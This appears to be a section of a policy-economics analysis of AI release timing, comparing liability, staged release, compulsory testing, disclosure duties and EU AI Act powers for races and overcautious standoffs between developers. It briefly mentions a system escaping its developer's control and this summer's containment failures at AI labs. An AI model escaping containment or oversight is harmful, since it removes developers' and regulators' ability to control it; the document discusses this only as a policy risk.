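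Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That decision will be harder if a rival has released a much better model by then.

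## Which policies correct which error

Anthropic's delay was voluntary, and Amodei wants the law to impose similar delays on everyone. Whether such a law would help depends on which mistake developers would otherwise make. In the race and standoff examples, a failed system costs its developer L = 1. Raising L by more than 10 per cent would end the race, because neither developer would then want to match an early release. In the standoff, both developers already wait, although an early release would earn them more. Liability L would have to fall by about 6 per cent before one of them released.

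A law that raised liability for the whole industry would therefore end the race and prolong the standoff. If liability rose by more than 9 per cent, waiting would also become the most profitable choice for the two developers in the standoff. Waiting would then no longer be a mistake by the joint-profit benchmark, but users would still be without the product.

| Remedy | Force it acts on | Effect when deployment is too reckless | Effect when it is already too cautious |
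|---|---|---|---|
| Higher liability | A developer's own loss from a failure | Discourages early release | Prolongs the delay |
| Compulsory testing | What developers know before release | Stops early release while tests run | Forbids the release that would have produced evidence |
| Staged release | The cost of producing evidence | Limits the damage and the customers won by going first | Makes going first cheaper, but can't make anyone start |
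| Common limit on pace | Fear of being left behind, and harm to rivals | Lets everyone slow down together | Does nothing, or adds to the delay |
| Duty to disclose failures | The information spillover | Warns rivals, but may not slow a winner-take-all race | Strengthens the reason to wait |
| Reward for early evidence | The private cost of going first | Makes the race worse if it rewards release | Pays for evidence that others would use free of charge |

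### Why a tax on harm can fail

The liability rule L = D/(1 + C) assumes that developers and the government agree on the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues study the case where they disagree. Their model has a single developer, so it contains neither racing nor free-riding. The developer ignores most of the harm to others and also expects that harm to be smaller than society does.

Some invented figures show the problem. A system earns its developer 1 per user in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, each person's use does 5 of harm to other people. The regulator thinks this is 30 per cent likely, so the expected harm of 1.5 exceeds the benefit. An optimistic developer thinks it is only 10 per cent likely. Releasing the system to a share m of users in the first period reveals the truth with probability √m. By the regulator's estimate, the value of such a trial is

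$$0.7\sqrt{m}-0.5m$$

The first term is the chance of learning the truth multiplied by the expected gain from a safe system in the second period. The second term is the expected net harm during the trial. The best trial covers 49 per cent of users.

If the regulator made developers pay for whatever harm occurs, a developer that shared the regulator's view would choose the 49 per cent trial by itself. The optimist expects to pay only 0.5 per user, so it would release to everyone. Tripling the payment would reduce the optimist's release to 81 per cent of users, which is still too many, but it would shrink the trial run by the developer that shares the regulator's view to 1 per cent. Heavy penalties can thus make the developer with the more accurate view far too cautious.

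The regulator could instead charge 1.50 per user in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This removes the disagreement about the size of the bill, but the optimist also expects better news from the trial. It values the trial at 0.9√m − 0.5m and again chooses to serve 81 per cent of users. To reduce that share to 49 per cent, the regulator would have to charge the optimist 1.64 per user, while charging 1.50 to a developer that shared the regulator's view. But no developer would admit to being the optimist, because it would then be charged more. If the regulator charged both developers 1.57, the optimist would serve 62 per cent of users and the other developer 38 per cent.

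Payment after the event is even less effective when companies can pay only a limited amount. If a developer can lose no more than its revenue of 1 per user, it expects to pay only 0.3 per user even if it accepts that the risk is 30 per cent, so it releases to everyone.

### A trial first, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides, using its own beliefs, whether immediate release would do more good than harm. If so, it allows full release; otherwise, it caps the number of users at the size of the best trial, which is 49 per cent in their example. In the second stage, it uses the results to decide whether to approve general release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the example, it also orders withdrawal if the trial reveals nothing.

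The rule works without any knowledge of what developers believe, because every developer in the model wants to serve at least as many users as the cap allows and so stops exactly at the cap. If nobody can reverse a release, a trial cannot inform any later decision, so the regulator either allows or forbids the system.

This result is strong, but it addresses only excessive deployment. The rule caps the share of users a developer can serve, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than society. A developer that holds back because it fears lawsuits or hopes a rival will go first might want to serve 5 per cent of users or none, and a cap of 49 per cent wouldn't lead it to serve more.

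The rule's benefit also depends on how accurate the regulator's estimate is, because welfare in the model is calculated from the regulator's beliefs. If the optimist is right and the true risk is 10 per cent, full release would be worth 1.4 per potential user over the two periods. The two-stage rule would be worth only about 0.9, because half the users wait and the regulator blocks a probably safe system whenever the trial is uninformative.

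Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their conclusion as their model has developed. In the 2023 version, they found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. They now see the European Union's approach as closer to their two-stage rule, and the American reliance on lawsuits as better suited to situations where developers know more about the risks than regulators do.

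### Small releases in the race and the standoff

Staged release looks even better when there are two developers. Suppose one developer may release to a tenth of the market, and that this does a tenth of the harm but is enough to reveal whether the systems are safe. In the race example with harm of D = 10 and users who gain twice what they pay, the small release is worth 0.89 to society, compared with 0.26 if both developers wait and test. In the standoff example with the same values, it is worth 0.63, compared with −1.57.

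It also gives a developer in the standoff a reason to go first. Even without gaining a lasting advantage, the developer could expect to earn 0.166 from the small release, compared with 0.054 if both waited. Each would still prefer the other to start, because the one that waits while the other releases earns 0.190, so somebody may have to decide which goes first.

Both assumptions matter a great deal. In the race example, a small release that replaced the developers' own tests would have to expose about 89 per cent of unsafe systems to do better than waiting. The harm must also be smaller when fewer people use the system. That assumption is reasonable for bad medical advice, but a system that escapes its developer's control could do as much damage from a trial as from a full release.

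Competition can also cut trials short. In Qi's preliminary model, developers spend less time on limited release when the first-mover advantage is larger, because every customer they turn away may permanently go to a rival. A cap that applied to all developers would reduce that pressure.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* considers misuse when defenders get access to a system before attackers and can use it to repair weaknesses. Liability encourages more spending on defence, but attackers who expect repairs will hurry, so the extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. Partial liability may then be better than full liability. If early access for everyone is valuable enough, the best policy may combine a shorter head start for defenders with weaker liability.

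### Why better tests don't always help

Better tests make waiting more attractive, but they can widen the range of risks at which a wasteful race is possible. In the race example, that range is p between 0.55 and 0.58. A perfect test, with the other figures unchanged, widens it to between 0.50 and 0.58.

The upper end of the range stays where it is because a developer that expects its rival to release will learn the truth from the rival's product and has no use for its own test. It only has to decide whether to give up customers in the meantime. The lower end falls because a better test makes joint waiting more profitable. Between 0.50 and 0.55, the developers act as they did before, but by releasing too early they now forgo a good test.

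Better tests are still desirable because they prevent harm whenever developers do wait. But a government that pays for them may also need a way to make developers use them.

Compulsory testing delays release, because a developer that must test for a full period can't release in the first. In the race example, both developers need that delay. But suppose the developers in the standoff example have a test that catches only 65 per cent of unsafe systems. One of them would then release early, and would be right to do so. A testing requirement would prevent that release and reduce the pair's combined profit from 0.14 to 0.02, because the test is a poor substitute for the evidence the release would have produced.

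### Taxes, standards and compulsory waits

Even a tax that correctly measures harm leaves developers with a reason to release just before their rivals. In an example from Qi's preprint, a minor source, the best release date for society is after about two years and eight months, but a tax equal to the harm only moves the first release from less than five months to just over nine. The tax closes less than a fifth of the gap in time but 54 per cent of the gap in welfare, because the earliest releases are the most harmful.

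A minimum safety standard closes the whole gap in this model, since no developer can win customers with a system that falls short of it. But the regulator has to set the standard correctly, and one that is too strict makes developers too cautious.

Qi also finds that a compulsory wait can backfire. If developers must freeze a system while regulators review it, they submit it sooner to keep their place in the queue. In the example, a review of about ten weeks leaves the release date unchanged, but the system reaches only 17 per cent of its potential quality instead of 32 per cent. This loss does not occur if developers can keep improving the system during the review, and the analysis does not include anything the reviewers might find. A law could avoid the problem by letting developers correct faults without losing their place.

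A shared limit on pace, like the research rule in Gan's model, reduces developers' fear of being left behind. A limit on capability can slow a race without affecting the release of finished systems. A limit on release dates, however, has the same drawback as compulsory testing when one developer would have been right to release first.

### Disclosure and rewards

What developers must disclose, and when, makes a large difference. A duty to share test results before release helps in both examples. In the standoff, waiting becomes the right decision once a single failed test stops both developers. In the race, each developer could expect 0.217 from waiting and comparing results, more than the 0.188 it would earn by going first. The race could still continue if each expected the other to release anyway. Each developer would also have to keep running good tests.

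A duty to disclose accidents after release strengthens free-riding. In the accident model with p = 0.5, developers all release fully if they cannot see one another's accidents, but hold back if they can. Sharing the evidence still leaves them better off, so the slower deployment is a reason to pay the developers that produce the evidence rather than to keep accidents secret.

In the standoff example, a prize of 0.03 would be enough to make one developer release first. The other would gain about 0.06 from watching, so a levy on developers that release later could fund the prize. But in the race example, if the first mover kept only 60 per cent of the market, both developers would rightly wait, and the same prize would tempt one of them to release early. A government could reduce that risk by rewarding published evidence from a small trial or a new test, whatever the result, instead of a product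 launch.

### Changing the market

Choi and colleagues aim their own policy advice at the race, because they consider disasters so harmful that early release is always wrong. Besides liability, they suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reduce the advantage of releasing first. They also want academic researchers to have more computing power and data, so that the industry relies less on a few similar methods.

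Weaker first-mover advantages would prolong a standoff, whereas greater variety could help with both errors. But increasing variety would take years, and Choi and colleagues doubt that governments can do much about either cause. They conclude that direct regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

### The European Union's powers

The Act now gives the European Commission, the Union's executive, several of these tools for general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The first two powers resemble the two-stage rule. The fine is a weak form of liability for large disasters, because a company with a turnover of €30 billion would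 pay at most €900 million. None of the three powers can make an overcautious developer release a model.

The summer's containment failures were the first test of these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month.

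Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some argue the Act's research exemption excludes such tests. If the law applied only once a product was on the market, developers could avoid its requirements by keeping their strongest systems for internal use, where outsiders learn least about them. If it also covered testing, developers would have more reason to contain their tests properly, but perhaps also to run fewer of them.

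Enforcement could also discourage disclosure. The AI Office's questions followed incidents that both companies had made public. If regulators fine only the companies that report their failures, other developers will have less reason to report theirs. Lower penalties for prompt reporting and higher ones for concealment would reduce that problem.

### How a regulator could tell which error it faces

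A developer's reasons for changing a release date might reveal which error it is making, though the dates alone won't. A free-riding developer changes its plans after learning how a rival's product has behaved, while a racing developer changes them after learning the rival's launch date, before there is any evidence about safety. Internal messages and board papers would often show which news prompted the change, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for them.

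It could also measure the precision of tests directly by giving testers a set of models with planted flaws. The share of flaws they caught would be an estimate of β, at least for flaws of that kind. Repeating the exercise with half the usual time would show how much safety a developer loses by hurrying.

The probability of being unsafe is harder to estimate. Insurance premiums might have provided an independent estimate, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. This suggests that insurers find the risk hard to price, but it doesn't show whether the risk is high.

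Informed observers can see opposite errors in the same release. Guerreiro and colleagues present Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as the kind of trial their theory recommends. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, and that needless delays may already have begun. Its author thinks public deployment looks good by most people's values, unless they care mainly about misuse in the following weeks or months, and worries that delay could help concentrate power in a few hands.

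A dated record of the flaws found during the restricted release would help settle the disagreement. The caution was probably worthwhile if serious flaws kept appearing until the end, but if the last one appeared in the first two weeks, Anthropic could probably have opened access sooner.
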